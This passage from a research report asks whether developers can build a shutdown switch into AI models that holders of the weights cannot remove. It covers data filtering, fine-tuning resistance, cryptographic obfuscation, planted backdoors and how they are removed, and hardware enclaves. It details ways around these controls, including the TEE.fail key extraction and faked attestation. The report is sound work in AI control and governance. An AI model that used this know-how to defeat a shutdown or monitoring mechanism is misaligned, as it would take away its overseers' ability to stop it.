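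This method tolerates some missing labels. Once the reserved part has specialised in a subject, unlabelled texts about it also mostly change that part. The team tested this on a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. Even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the network learned only about 2% of what that text would normally have taught it.

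The team also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed with RMU, a common post-training method, needed only 13 million.

| Study and method | Weights in the model | Subject left out | Tokens used to relearn it | Share of original training |
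|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, filtering | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | 305 million, where the test ended | 0.055% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
| Shilov and colleagues, removable part | 254 million | Biology | 92 million | 2.5% |

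The shares in the last column differ by a factor of about 5,000. The studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery, so the table can't show which method is best. With results this varied, a developer can't use a figure from one of these experiments to promise that a new model will resist the same amount of training.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a separate module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer can include or leave out each module, so one training run produces many versions of a model. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, leaving out a module worked about as well as filtering the data. Training five separate filtered models would have taken five times as much computing.

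Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the dangerous modules from a model before releasing its weights. If the developer only turned the modules off, the holder could turn them back on, and the team found that doing so fully restored the capability.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a similar method to unwanted behaviour in models with up to 32 billion weights. This could help a developer remove such behaviour before release. But the developer wants to keep a shutdown response, and putting it in a separate part of the network might make it easier for a holder of the weights to find and delete.

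### What filtering can't keep out

A model can use information it never learned in training if someone puts it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions about biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given a summary of the relevant paper. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful subjects, prevented models from using the summary this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied summary.

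A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. The researchers argue that the model might then add little, because a person could run the same search. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a long technical paper that the person couldn't understand without help.

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers also found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The reason is hard to tell because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. In the worst-case biology test by Wallace and colleagues, the model could also have used its web browser to find some of the information that filtering had removed.

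The results are also weaker for behaviours such as toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* examined another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, but a model doesn't need such facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Rathi and Radford add that the words used in toxic text still appear elsewhere in the training data.

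Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about that subject. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The version with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. If someone trained these refusals away, the model would still give poor answers on the filtered subject.

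Hacking is harder to leave out of a model, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Roland and colleagues did separate cybersecurity from other subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on cybersecurity, not whether it could break into a computer. A model very good at writing and analysing software might be able to break into one without having read any of those papers. Removing enough data to prevent this could make the model much less useful to programmers.

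### A limit set before release

Leaving knowledge out of a model makes one kind of misuse harder on every copy, including stolen copies and those on computers with no internet connection. It lasts longer than a trained refusal, particularly where the missing data is hard to get. But the developer has to choose which subject to leave out before training. If people later find another dangerous use for the model, the developer can filter the training data only for its successor.

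Leaving knowledge out of a model also limits every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. Shilov and colleagues propose keeping two versions of a model, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. The developer could host the complete version itself, but would have to protect those weights from theft.

Leaving knowledge out of a model doesn't give anyone a way to stop the model once it is running. Leaving out virology, for example, would hardly hinder a criminal who uses the model for fraud. To prevent fraud as well, the developer would have to leave out the ordinary language skills that make the model worth releasing.

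## Does theory rule out a switch that the holder of the weights cannot remove?

Researchers have broken most of the defences that developers have tried, but somebody could still invent a better one. An argument that rules this out has to cover every possible defence. The most general one needs only a few facts about the holder's position:

1. The holder runs the model on their own machine, so they control every computation and can inspect, change or skip any of it.
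2. The developer has to finish the switch before release. The holder can then study it for as long as they like, and the developer can't respond.
3. Whatever the switch does, the holder can train an equally capable model from scratch, or train one to imitate the outputs of the model they have.
4. Getting rid of the switch therefore never has to cost more than the cheaper of those two options.

This rules out a switch in the weights that nobody could ever remove. A switch could still take more resources to remove than almost anyone has, because this sets a maximum on the resources needed but no minimum.

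Someone who holds a model's weights can change any of them, but may not know which changes would disable the switch and which would ruin the model. Similarly, people can copy, edit and delete an encrypted file without being able to read it. A model is harder to protect than a file because it has to run without revealing its secret, and cryptographers have studied whether a program can do this. The holder also couldn't inspect everything if their hardware hid part of the computation from them.

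Having to commit first is a disadvantage, but it doesn't rule out a secure design. Some encryption methods have withstood decades of attacks after their designers published them. They rely on a secret key that stays with its owner and on mathematical problems that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly. So far, no switch in a model's weights has comparable support.

Retraining is always possible in principle, but it takes money, chips, data and skilled staff. Few people who download a model could spend $100 million to replace it, though a government or a large company could. Training another model to imitate it may be cheaper, but only works while the original still produces outputs. A switch that cost nearly as much to remove as the model cost to train would stop most holders, at least until someone who could afford to remove it shared the resulting model.

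### How fast does the ceiling fall?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better training methods lower this ceiling. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, then compared each model's position with the computing used to train it. Their formula is

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is the amount of computing used in training, k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The team's central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6.

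If cost follows computing, a model that costs C₀ to train today will cost C₀/6ᵗ to match after t years. For a $100 million model, the ceiling after three years is

$100 million ÷ 6³ ≈ $460,000

This estimate assumes that the price of computing stays the same and that the sixfold improvement continues for three years. It also assumes that the holder can use the best methods available at the time, some of which companies keep secret. It counts the whole $100 million as computing costs, although some of that money would go to data, staff and failed experiments. Ho and colleagues also assume that small and large models improve at the same rate, because they didn't have enough data to check.

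The rate is very uncertain. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. One generation implied a fourfold improvement a year and another implied twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement to 50-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an older estimate of about threefold.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Cost of matching a $100 million model after three years |
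|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range in Ho and colleagues | $100 million |
| 3-fold | Older estimate | $3.7 million |
| 6-fold | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | $460,000 |
| 50-fold | Top of the range in Ho and colleagues | $800 |

The last figure is hard to believe, and Ho's team is suspicious of the Llama data behind the highest estimates. But even the threefold rate would bring the ceiling within reach of many companies in three years. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, which would reduce the $460,000 to about $210,000 over the same three years. It also warns that automating AI research could speed up progress in training methods.

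The same formula shows how long a perfect switch would hold out against someone with a budget of B:

t = ln(C₀/B) ÷ ln(6)

Starting from $100 million, it would last about 2.6 years against a holder with $1 million and 5.1 years against one with $10,000. At the threefold rate, it would last 4.2 and 8.4 years, respectively.

A business may not care that it could cheaply reproduce a three-year-old model, because by then it will probably want a newer one. The falling cost of reproducing a model matters more if the developer built the switch to contain a dangerous ability, because a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear.

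### Can a developer make fine-tuning too slow to be worthwhile?

In practice, holders usually remove a safeguard by fine-tuning, which costs far less than the ceiling. A developer could try to raise that cost to the ceiling by making the released model very slow to train. Rosati and colleagues tested existing defences, including data filtering, and also worked out the limits of this approach.

The speed of training depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss depends on one weight w and equals ½cw², where c is the curvature. The lowest loss is at w = 0. Each training step multiplies w by

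1 − ηc

where η is the learning rate, a number that sets the size of the steps. If η is greater than 2/c, each step overshoots so far that w ends up further from zero than before, and training fails. Higher curvature therefore forces whoever is training the model to take smaller steps. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise found that high curvature limits the range of learning rates at which training is stable.

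A real model has billions of weights, and the direction in which the loss curves most sharply limits the learning rate for all of them. If the curvature in that direction were a million times the curvature in the direction a holder wanted to move, each step would cover at most about two millionths of the remaining distance.

Rosati and colleagues use this in their defence, SpecDef. Before release, the developer alters the weights once to greatly increase the curvature without changing the model's answers. The team proves that this slows ordinary fine-tuning. Even with the best possible gradient-only method, the number of steps needed to guarantee a given result grows with the square root of the curvature. If the curvature is high enough, any learning rate small enough to be stable is too small for the computer's arithmetic to register the changes.

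SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. The team applied it to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, then tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge that another method had suppressed. With a strong enough version of the defence, fine-tuning ruined the model at all five learning rates tested. The defence itself changed the model's scores on four general tests by no more than one percentage point. It also worked on a model with 20 billion weights, and three training methods designed to cope with curvature failed to overcome it.

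SpecDef can't distinguish harmful training from other training, so it blocks both. This is partly an advantage for a shutdown response, because someone restoring a switched-off model would train it on ordinary answers. But it would also stop a hospital from adapting the model to its own records.

The same paper proves that a holder who understands the defence can undo it. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that slow training by raising the curvature while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. The holder can restore fast training, but doing so increases the model's size linearly. The proof assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network other than the weights don't greatly amplify signals. The team considers both assumptions reasonable for common designs. Under them, the developer can raise the curvature without limit only through the weights, which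 the holder has.

The resources an attacker needs also grow much more slowly than the strength of the defence. On a small model, with 360 million weights before the defence, making SpecDef 100 times stronger increased the model size the attacker needed from about four to about ten times that of the defended model. In the most demanding case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

A tenfold increase in the cost of removal would still leave it far below the ceiling. For a $50 attack on a $10 million model, the ratio of removal cost to training cost would rise only from 0.000005 to 0.00005. Rosati and colleagues conclude that SpecDef could help prevent accidental removal but wouldn't stop a government that wanted to undo it.

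The theorem doesn't cover every conceivable defence. Rosati and colleagues reject two other ways to slow training, for good reasons that aren't part of the proof. The first is to move the released weights further from what the attacker wants, which they doubt would work because a trained model already starts close to most things people fine-tune it for. The second is to trap the training at a point from which it can't improve, but such traps are rare, hard to find and possible to escape.

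*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives identical answers and never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method. This holds however many steps the holder takes and whatever they train the network to do. But the proof covers only gradient descent on the network as delivered, so it gives no protection against a holder who changes the weights in other ways.

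### Could cryptography hide the switch?

A holder who couldn't understand the model's code and weights might be unable to separate the switch from the rest. Obfuscation is meant to prevent that understanding by rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is unintelligible. Under the ideal form, called a virtual black box, someone with the rewritten program can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by running it and looking at the results. Barak, one of the first cryptographers to study obfuscation in theory, lists digital rights management among its possible uses. That use is close to what a shutdown mechanism requires, because the seller wants to control a program on the buyer's machine.

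*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no obfuscator can hide everything except input-output behavior for every program. The proof constructs a family of functions, each with a secret yes-or-no property. Anyone who has a program that computes one of these functions, however scrambled, can work out the property efficiently, because they can use the program itself as an input. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can do little better than guess.

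The result also applies to obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under common cryptographic assumptions, it extends to programs built from a fixed number of layers of simple units that each add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Simple neural networks work similarly, so a model's structure doesn't exempt it from the result.

However, Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", because they designed the functions to leak a secret. They didn't prove that a language model with a shutdown switch is impossible to obfuscate, and they left open whether weaker kinds of obfuscation could protect software.

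The main weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It guarantees that if two programs are the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. A model with a switch and one without it give different answers after a shutdown, so iO alone doesn't guarantee that the switch stays hidden.

iO can hide more when combined with other cryptographic tools. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a program's answer to one randomly chosen input while leaving nearly all its other answers alone. A defender then sees a program and an input and has to say whether the input triggers the change. The paper shows that if iO and another standard cryptographic tool exist, no efficient strategy works for all programs of manageable size.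 A holder who screened every message for a hidden shutdown command might face the same problem. But the result concerns the hardest cases, and the paper gives a very fast way to spot the trigger in simpler programs, such as small decision trees.

Even with perfect obfuscation, the holder would still control the program's inputs. A switch that waits for a stop message does nothing if the holder never passes the message on. A switch that requires an up-to-date licence depends on the current date, which the holder can falsify unless the program has its own trustworthy clock. The developer could instead build the model to run only when each prompt comes with a new digital signature, and shut it down by refusing to sign. But the holder would then need the developer's permission for every request, which gives up much of the benefit of running the model independently.

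The amount of computation iO requires is a more immediate obstacle. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) says that iO "remains far from practical". One major reason is that many schemes have to repeat a computationally heavy encryption procedure for each bit of the input. The paper tries to replace this procedure with matrix multiplications, which need less computation. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, conceded in June 2026 that a secure, usable version was still out of reach.

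A language model would be extremely hard to obfuscate. PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make iO practical, lists obfuscation for inputs of at least 64 bits among its aims for 2026. Sixty-four bits hold about eight characters of plain text, while a one-page prompt contains thousands. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token also does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications per token.

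If obfuscation made each calculation a million times more expensive, an answer that now costs a tenth of a cent would cost $1,000. After 100,000 answers, the user would have spent enough to train a $100 million model from scratch. The million is an invented figure, but the example shows that obfuscation has to be cheap as well as secure. Honest customers pay the extra cost every time they use the model, while someone who removes the switch pays only once.

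### Why doesn't "undetectable" mean "unremovable"?

A developer could also plant a shutdown response that the holder can't find. Security researchers call such hidden behaviour a backdoor, and they usually study it as an attack by a dishonest supplier on a customer. With a shutdown switch, the supplier would be the developer and the customer would be the holder trying to remove it.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank can test the model on ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

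The team gives two ways to plant such a backdoor, with different strengths:

| Method | What the holder can't do | Weakness as a shutdown switch |
|---|---|---|
| Add a check for a secret digital signature to any model | Find an input that triggers the backdoor, or make a new trigger after seeing old ones | Someone who reads the code may see the check |
| Tamper with the random numbers used to train certain simple networks | Tell whether there is a backdoor, even with all the weights and training data | One observed trigger reveals the key to all the others |

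Both guarantees hold against anyone who can't solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The stronger guarantee, which holds even against someone who can see all the weights, covers only networks with a single hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. The team left open whether any ordinary training method could produce a backdoor with both protections.

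But a holder doesn't have to find a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 40 and 25 safely, you can pick a random number, say 7, ask the program for 40 + 7 and 25 − 7, and then ask it to add the two results. This also gives 65, but without asking for 40 + 25 directly. If you repeat this with different random numbers and take the most common answer, it is very likely to be right, although you never find out which inputs were bad.

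The 2024 paper proves that similar methods, which don't require access to the weights, can remove backdoors from models whose correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as an approximately linear relationship. It doesn't show that they work for language, where there is no comparable formula for splitting a question into random parts and combining the answers. As before, removal is useful only if it costs less than training a new model. An undetectable switch therefore isn't necessarily permanent, but these results don't give the holder of a language model a way to remove one.

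How a developer plants a switch also affects how well it can stay hidden. The simplest way would be to train the model on examples labelled "stop" or "continue" according to a secret rule. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the rule enters the training only through the labels, someone with the weights can reconstruct it from as many labelled examples as the developer used. The developer's training procedure has to learn the rule from examples, so the other person can run the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the developer can't train it into the model either.

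Kaneko's experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights fit this result. Planting and reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but did no better than chance when it was built on a hard cryptographic problem.

To use this proof, a holder would need examples of messages that trigger the switch, and there might be none to collect if the developer had never used it. The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights. It covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the behaviour. A holder might recover the rule and still be unable to remove the behaviour from the model, or might remove it without learning the rule.

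A hidden switch would also create risks for honest users. Anyone who stole the key could stop every copy that accepted it, including copies in hospitals. And if customers can't detect a backdoor, they can't check that the developer planted only a shutdown switch and not something like the loan company's secret approvals.

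## Can weights be delivered so that they run only inside approved hardware?

A switch inside a model's weights is hard to protect because anyone who holds the weights can read and change them. A developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights before delivery and releasing the key only to hardware that hides the decrypted weights from its owner. The customer can then run the model in their own building without ever having a readable copy. If the developer stops renewing permission to use the key, the model stops running.

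The machine still has to decrypt the weights somewhere, because it needs the actual numbers for its calculations. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they aren't yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

The decryption therefore happens in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a processor built to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The operating system can't read the enclave's memory, and debugging tools don't work inside it. The hardware can also prove to the developer that the enclave is running the approved software, a process called remote attestation.

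Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover both the GPU and the server's main processor. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own protected mode, but Intel explains that trust in the GPU's enclave depends on the main processor's enclave, which also manages the data passing between them. If the main processor's protection fails, the GPU's can fail too.

### From encrypted file to running model

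NVIDIA has published a design for running closed models on customers' premises. The first six steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, which ends once the model is running. A shutdown mechanism also needs the seventh step.

| Step | What happens | Who has to be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Packaging | The developer encrypts the weights, signs the software that will run them and sets the conditions for releasing the key | The developer, to keep its own readable copies safe |
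| 2. Start-up | The customer starts the software inside an enclave | The customer, but only to keep the machine running |
| 3. Evidence | The processor and GPU sign a statement of their identity, settings and software | The chip makers, to measure correctly and keep the signing keys secret |
| 4. Checking | A verifier compares the statement with a list of approved values | Whoever runs the verifier |
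| 5. Key release | A key server sends the key to the enclave if the statement passes | Whoever administers the key server |
| 6. Running | The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests | The chip makers, to keep the memory secret, and the developer, to write software that doesn't leak |
| 7. Renewal | The software requests more time and stops the model if none is granted | Whoever grants renewals, and the maker of the enclave's clock |

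Each signed statement includes a new random number from the verifier, so a customer can't record a good statement and reuse it. The verifier also rejects a statement if it shows unexpected software or disabled security features, or if the chip maker has revoked its certificate. If the key server is down or refuses a request, the enclave gets no key and the model doesn't start.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the customer can still switch off the machine or block its network connection. This is a weakness if other people depend on the service, but it doesn't harm a shutdown mechanism, because the model stops either way.

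The customer also takes a risk, because it may not be able to read the software it runs in its own building. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect the customer against malicious software from the developer, and NVIDIA suggests that some customers may want a source-code review or an outside audit.

The location of the key server determines who controls the switch. In NVIDIA's design, the developer loads the keys and release conditions into a server on the customer's premises. The developer can withdraw permission later only if it can still update that server or if the conditions include an end date. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* also lets customers run the verifier themselves, which helps sites with no internet connection but gives the customer more control. The switch is reliable only if the developer or an independent body runs the server that grants renewals.

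Intel can already act as an independent verifier for Google's cloud service Confidential Space, checking attestations before a key server releases any keys, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). A similar arrangement on customers' premises could let a third party confirm that a site runs the approved software, though someone would still have to decide when to refuse renewal.

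### How fast would a 24-hour key stop a model?

The software has to stop the model and erase the weights when the permitted time runs out, because decrypted weights stay readable in the enclave's memory even after the key expires. Attestation lets the developer check that the software contains this rule. The enclave also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes clocks and counters that only go up among the components for such hardware.

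Suppose the software contacts the developer every hour, and each successful contact allows the model to run for another 24 hours. If the developer decides to stop the model just after a renewal, it can run for another 24 hours. If the decision comes just before the next renewal, it can run for about 23. In general, with permission lasting L hours and renewals every r hours, the model stops between

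L − r and L hours

after the decision. The developer could also send an order to stop immediately, but a customer who wanted to keep using the model could block the message. The 24-hour limit would still apply, because blocking messages also blocks renewals.

A site that loses its connection is in the same position, because the software can't distinguish a broken cable from a refusal. In a 48-hour outage, the model would keep working for the first 23 to 24 hours and be off for the rest. If the server restarted during the outage, it would lose the weights from its memory and might need to fetch the key again before running the model.

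Frequent renewals protect the customer from brief network faults without lengthening the maximum delay. If the software contacted the developer only near the end of its 24 hours, a fault at that point could stop the model.

The developer can't offer a fast shutdown and also let the model keep running through long outages. Permission to run that lasts 30 days would suit a ship or a remote clinic, but could leave a dangerous model running for a month after an order to stop it. A 24-hour limit would stop the model more slowly than Anthropic shut down its hosted Fable 5 model in June 2026, but much faster than trying to recall an ordinary download.

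### Closed models on customers' own machines

Google already sells something close to this design. It entered public preview on 3 September 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025). The customer buys a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in a Google-certified configuration and gives Google the machine's identifying numbers. A Google technician then installs the software on site. The documented version runs Gemini 2.5 Flash.

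The server must stay in contact with Google through Intel's remote attestation service. According to Google Cloud, if the connection fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines containing the model shut down until the connection is restored. Google describes this as a security check, but it could presumably stop a customer's copy by refusing to continue the check. This is the clearest example of a working shutdown mechanism on hardware that a customer owns.

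Google also supplies Gemini to sites with no outside connection, where regular checks with Google are impossible. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, April 2026) announced a preview of newer Gemini Flash models for connected customers. Google already supported disconnected customers.

Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers a disconnected Gemini server that customers can keep in their own buildings. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the safeguards in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The weights exist only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer must return it. To update the model, the customer either connects the machine briefly to Google or exchanges it for another.

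Driggers was promoting a product, and the article contains no independent test of these safeguards. The safeguards are also mainly designed to protect the weights. While the machine stays powered and disconnected, Google can't send it a refusal. To stop the model, Google would need to have built in an expiry date or to send someone to collect the server.

Other companies use similar protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a joint project by Dell and SpaceXAI to protect closed weights on customers' premises, and one by Deepgram and Fortanix for voice models.

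The protection is also fast enough for ordinary use, unlike cryptographic obfuscation, which might hide a switch without special hardware. NVIDIA reports that models can run at up to 98% of their unprotected speed, although this is the chip maker's own figure for the best case.

### Tying weights to one kind of chip

Even without an enclave, a developer can change the weights so that they work properly only on certain hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of lock in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*.

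A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on an unapproved chip. Chips differ in the number formats and shortcuts they support, so the team trained models to work in one form and fail in another. One small image model scored 93% in the approved form and 10% in the other, no better than guessing among ten categories.

Someone with a different chip could still imitate the approved one in software. For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, doing so roughly halved the speed, which many people would accept to get a free model. Retraining could also weaken the locks. In one setting, image models recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, but in other settings they never fully recovered.

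A hard lock scrambles the weights using a physical characteristic of the approved chip as the key. One option is the exact time the chip takes to do a fixed calculation. This gives at most 20 bits, or about a million possible keys, so the team also looked for ways to make each guess take longer to check. Another option, the state of the chip's memory when it starts up, could give a key too long to guess.

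Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks is secure on its own. They also assume the attacker doesn't have the approved hardware, but a customer needs it to run the model. The locks could make weights less useful if they are stolen on the way to the customer, but they don't let the developer stop the customer's copy later.

A developer could also keep only part of the model in an enclave and let the rest run on ordinary hardware. This needs less protected memory, but the customer could read all the weights outside the enclave and might be able to train a replacement for the missing part. If that part is small, training a replacement would probably cost much less than training a new model. Keeping more of the model in the enclave makes replacement harder but requires more protected memory.

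### What did TEE.fail break?

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves in recent server processors. Their paper, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), reports extracting secret keys from both Intel and AMD enclaves. On Intel machines, these included the keys used for attestation, even though the machines had every security update and Intel's system rated them as trusted.

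The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier estimates for this type of attack. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that it takes three minutes. A customer who keeps the server in their own building already has physical access and plenty of time.

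The enclave failed to keep its memory secret, and a valid attestation no longer proved that an enclave was protecting the work. In one test, Chuang's team passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection. A key server that accepted such a false attestation would send the model's key to a machine where the customer could read the weights.

The team could also use a key taken from one Intel machine to sign false attestations for other machines, so a customer might not need to tamper with the server that was supposed to run the model. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only if it finds out about the theft.

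Google's documentation for its connected Gemini service specifies a processor from the same Intel generation as those Chuang and colleagues attacked. This doesn't show that anyone could extract Gemini from the service, because the team did not report testing Google's product, and Google has other checks, including a record of each approved machine. But a product description isn't enough evidence for VentureBeat's claim that even physical possession of the Cirrascale server doesn't give access to the weights.

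Intel and AMD don't intend their enclaves to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Both companies published advisories, SecurityWeek reported, but neither planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel indicated an update couldn't change the memory encryption in its current processors. NVIDIA's documentation also excludes physical attacks.

These replies make sense for cloud computing, where a customer can choose a provider with guarded buildings. They are much less helpful for a shutdown mechanism on a customer's premises, where the person with access to the machine may be the one the mechanism is supposed to stop.

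Researchers disclosed two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, weeks before TEE.fail, though these worked only on an older type of memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists other enclave failures from 2023 to 2025, including HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU protections, calls them a major step forward but finds that their proprietary parts still make them hard for outside researchers to analyze.

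In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues studied Android apps that contain machine-learning models. They found that 41% of the apps didn't protect their models at all, and they extracted models from 66% of the apps that did, using fairly simple methods. Many of the protected apps relied on software encryption rather than an enclave, so the results are weak evidence about servers. But they show that an encrypted model can still be exposed when the app decrypts it for use.

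### Can guards or tamper seals fill the gap?

After TEE.fail, some enclave users began to accept only machines in known secure locations or individual processors on an approved list. For a model on a customer's premises, the developer could require a locked room, cameras and regular inspections. It could also put the server in a third party's data centre, which Cirrascale offers. The shutdown mechanism would then depend heavily on physical security, and the customer would lose some of the independence that made on-premises delivery attractive.

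Better hardware might reduce this dependence. RAND recommends enclaves for models whose theft would be especially dangerous, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND also wants those enclaves to withstand physical attacks. The server processors in the TEE.fail tests did not withstand them. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open problem to protect against well-funded attackers, possibly including governments.

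*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes the more modest standard that hardware should reliably reveal tampering even if it can't prevent it. Much of nuclear inspection works this way, and it could deter a bank or hospital that had signed a contract. It is less useful against a thief who doesn't care about being discovered. Someone may copy the weights before an inspector finds the broken seal.

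The removal cost is also low compared with the cost of training. If $1,000 of equipment were enough to remove the protection from a model that cost $10 million to train, the ratio of removal cost to training cost would be 0.0001. This is 20 times the ratio for the $50 fine-tuning attack, though neither figure includes skilled labour. Encryption adds an obstacle that money alone may not overcome, because the attacker needs access to a suitable server and either the encrypted model or a way to obtain it.

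### Why is one leak permanent?

If the developer discovers that a site has extracted the weights, it can refuse to renew that site's permission and fix the flaw at other sites. Neither step affects the extracted copy, which no longer needs a key. If the thief posts that copy online, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, just as if the developer had released the weights itself.

The risk grows with the number of sites. Suppose 200 customers each have a copy, and each site has an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of a year with no leak is

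(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%

These figures are invented, but they show how quickly a small risk at each site becomes a large one overall:

| Number of sites | Yearly chance of a leak at each site | Chance of no leak in one year | Chance of no leak in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 200 | 1% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 82% | 55% |

For a 95% chance of a year without a leak at any of 200 sites, the developer would need to cut each site's annual risk to about 1 in 3,900.

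Leaks at real sites aren't independent, because the sites use similar hardware and software. If weights leaked only when somebody found a flaw that exposed them at every site at once, and the chance of this was 1% a year, the chance of no leak in a year would be 99%, however many sites there are. But publishing a cheap attack on a common processor could push the risk at each site far above 1%. The calculation is most useful for comparing a release to ten customers with a release to hundreds.

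A leak would do less damage if whoever extracted the weights kept them secret. A company using them itself might keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit, and a government might also keep a stolen model secret. Only that one copy would then lack the switch. The developer could still stop the model at other sites, but it might not know that one copy was beyond its control.

Weights can also leak before they reach any customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the protection. For especially dangerous models, they suggest a developer might keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't read them directly.

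### Why can't this protect weights published in the clear?

All these controls depend on the customer having no readable copy of the weights. If a developer publishes the weights unencrypted, anyone can run them without requesting a key, and encrypting later downloads has no effect on the copies already made. Even customers with an encrypted version can then avoid the controls with almost no effort by downloading the public one.

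A developer could instead let anyone download an encrypted model, but release the keys only to approved hardware. This wouldn't be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users without approved hardware couldn't run the model and researchers couldn't inspect its weights. The developer could allow fine-tuning inside the enclave, which Google's cloud service already supports, but users could make only the changes that the approved software permitted.

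The design therefore best suits a limited number of known customers who want to run a closed model on their own premises and have little reason to steal it. Stopping a downloaded open-weight model would require something outside the file, such as a chip that blocks unlicensed work.

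## Can an AI chip be built to stop without a valid licence?

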